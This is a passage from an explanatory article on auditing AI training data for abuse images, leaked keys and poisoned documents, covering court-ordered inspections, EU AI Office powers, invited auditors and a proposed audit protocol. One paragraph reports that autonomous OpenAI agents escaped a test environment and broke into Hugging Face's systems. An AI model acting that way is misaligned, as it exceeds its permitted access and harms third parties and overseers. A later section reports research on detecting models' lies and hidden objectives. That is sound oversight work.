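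OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times should not have been using for storage. By this account, no data was lost and the Times only had to run its searches again. Both sides agree that the searches needed repeating, which suggests that auditors should be able to save their programs and results somewhere the developer's staff cannot alter.

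In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI over a more serious matter, its statement to the judge in September 2024 that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. They allege that an OpenAI employee's testimony in April 2026 showed that the company had already built such tools and used them to look for the publishers' articles. Much of the testimony is redacted, and OpenAI had earlier told the court that the tool in question did not do what the publishers were asking for. The request for a penalty was still pending in September 2026.

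An inspection is also limited to data that still exists. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share their internal communications about deleted training datasets with the authors suing the company, according to Law360.

A court order is more useful when the plaintiff has exact text to search for, as the publishers did with their own articles and the owner of a leaked key would. Someone who only suspects poisoning has no such text and may have no grounds to sue. In a case about abuse images, the plaintiff's experts could not lawfully view the images even in a secure room, so an authorised organisation would have to do the matching.

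### What regulators can demand

A regulator can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit. In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and has two main powers of investigation.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the EU AI Office can request a developer's documentation or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024). Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's service or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. This second power is for cases where the information already supplied is insufficient or the Act's scientific panel has warned of a systemic risk, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

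Neither description mentions the training corpus. The AI Office could probably use Article 91 to request records of how a developer removed illegal content, because developers must describe the removal process in their public summaries. It is less clear whether "necessary" information could include the whole corpus, and a company would have good reason to contest such a request.

The powers are also new. The AI Office gained them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some were about safety. Others were about copyright and transparency, and these were aimed especially at companies that had not published a summary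 of their training content. There is no public sign yet that the AI Office has examined a training corpus.

The AI Office may prefer not to use its formal powers. The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool. If these fail, the AI Office can order corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a company to withdraw a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Investigations could be long. Under draft rules from October 2026, certain investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to ten years in total, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

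Since 2 December 2026, EU law has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, under amendments described in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban gives regulators a reason to test what a system can produce, but it does not directly require anyone to check the training data for abuse images.

### Auditors whom the developer invites

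Auditors who lack the backing of a court or regulator need an invitation from the developer. A developer may hire an outside firm for one audit, or embed evaluators, which means letting them work inside the company for longer. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger number of outside auditors with more independence but less access.

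An invited review can be narrow. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Some of those limits may have had good security reasons, but readers of such a report cannot tell whether a redaction was justified or merely convenient for the developer. An auditor that hopes to be hired again also has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client. The contract can reduce both problems by limiting redactions to named categories, such as personal data, and letting the auditor publish a list of the questions and tests the developer refused.

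| Route | Who chooses the auditor | What sets the scope | What the public may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote query | The developer and the evaluator, by agreement | The programs that the developer approves | The results that the developer releases |
| Court-ordered inspection | The party suing, whose experts must sign a confidentiality agreement | The claims in the lawsuit and the judge's orders | Court filings, often redacted |
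| EU AI Office | The Commission | What is necessary to assess compliance or investigate systemic risk | What the Commission publishes, within the Act's rules on trade secrets |
| Contracted or embedded auditor | The developer | The contract | What the contract allows |

A plaintiff has the most freedom to choose a determined auditor, but its experts are hardly neutral. A regulator comes closest to being independent of both sides, if it has staff who can search a corpus of trillions of tokens.

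### What more access buys

Some experimental evidence suggests that seeing the data helps. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send prompts and read the outputs did not. Because the successful team had the weights as well as the data, the result does not show how much the data contributed.

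Goyal and colleagues' own experiments measured how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or more computation. They trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit:

- **Estimating unfairness.** The task was to measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries generally reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's inner layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.
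- **Detecting manipulation.** The task was to recognise when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. With the model's final answers alone, the AUC stayed at about 0.50, which is guessing, however many queries the auditor made. With full access to the inner layers it averaged about 0.69.
- **Detecting lies.** With 3,000 transcripts but no inner layers, the AUC averaged 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one inner layer it was 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer it was 0.98. On kinds of lie that the detectors had not trained on, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access.

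None of these tasks involved searching training data, so the results do not show how much access such a search needs. The manipulation task is the closest comparison, since a developer swapping responses resembles one swapping datasets. The publishers' 250 million prompts are more direct evidence, and they suggest that even an enormous number of queries is a poor substitute for the data when looking for particular items in a corpus.

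### Developers' objections

The trade-secret objection is the easiest to answer. An auditor looking for contaminants needs to know how many there are and where they came from, not how the developer mixed its sources. Statistics-only notes and approved summaries already allow for this. An auditor who could ask anything could still work out the mixture from many separate counts, so the developer can reasonably insist that every query be about a contaminant.

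Privacy is a harder problem. In the Times case, OpenAI (2025) objected that an order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations was disproportionate to the needs of the lawsuit. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026, after OpenAI had removed identifying details. The order covered chat logs rather than training data, but many developers train on users' chats, so the same objection would arise in an audit.

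OpenAI had protected the conversations with an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions, which the magistrate judge put at over 1,000 per conversation. According to the News Plaintiffs, she called the result unusable, and OpenAI later supplied a version with fewer redactions. An audit should therefore search the original data inside a protected system and redact only what comes out, because redacting passwords before the search would hide the secrets the auditor is looking for.

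Legal exposure is the hardest objection to answer. The publishers suing OpenAI want the court to count damages for each article separately. At the usual US minimum of $750 a work, 6.3 million articles could cost OpenAI $4.7 billion. An audit limited to contaminants would not look for copyrighted articles, but the developer might still fear that a plaintiff's lawyers would demand the auditor's records. If an audit confirms a match with abuse images, a US company may also be legally required to report it.

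A developer can reduce this risk by inviting the audit before training. Removing harmful content from a dataset takes little work at that stage, but removing its influence from a finished model may require retraining it. Congress could also protect companies that search in good faith, as the PROACTIV bill would.

### A model protocol for one audit

Suppose a developer agrees to an audit of one model for known abuse images, leaked access keys and copies of some poisoned documents that investigators have already recovered. An audit that avoids most of the problems above could work as follows:

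1. **Agree on the terms.** The auditor and the developer write down the claims to be tested, the searches, the permitted redactions and a publication date. Ideally a regulator or another independent body chooses the auditor.
2. **Fix the corpus.** The developer publishes a commitment to everything the model trained on, including the fine-tuning data, before it learns which items the auditor will search for. It keeps the hashes of any files it has deleted.
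3. **Check the copy.** A neutral host, or a program on attested hardware, calculates the fingerprint of the files and compares it with the published one.
4. **Add test items.** The host mixes harmless items into the copy, such as fake keys, invented documents written like the poisoned ones, and resized or cropped versions of innocent pictures whose hashes the list's owner has added to its list. The developer must not run this step, because it could compare the two copies and pick out the additions.
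5. **Run the searches.** The auditor tests each program on mock data first. The host then matches pictures against the hash list and searches the text for keys and poisoned documents.
6. **Confirm the hits.** An organisation that may lawfully view abuse images checks the picture matches. The services that issued the keys check whether they are real, and the auditor reads the suspected poisoned documents.
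7. **Publish the result.** The report gives the number of items searched, the raw and confirmed hits, and the recall and precision of each search. It also gives the date of the hash list, the thresholds, and any data or test that the developer refused.

The test items let the auditor quantify what an empty result rules out. If the search found 270 of 300 fake keys, its recall would be about 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 86 to 93 per cent. If it then found no real keys, the auditor could fairly confidently rule out two or more, because even at 86 per cent recall the chance of missing two independent keys would be about 2 per cent. The search would still have a 7 to 14 per cent chance of missing a single key.

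These figures apply only to contaminants that resemble the test items. Finding fake keys in a standard format is no evidence that the search would find passwords that people made up, and finding documents modelled on one attack is only weak evidence that it would find documents from another. The auditor should therefore publish a description of the test items after the audit, so that readers can judge which contaminants the search was likely to find.
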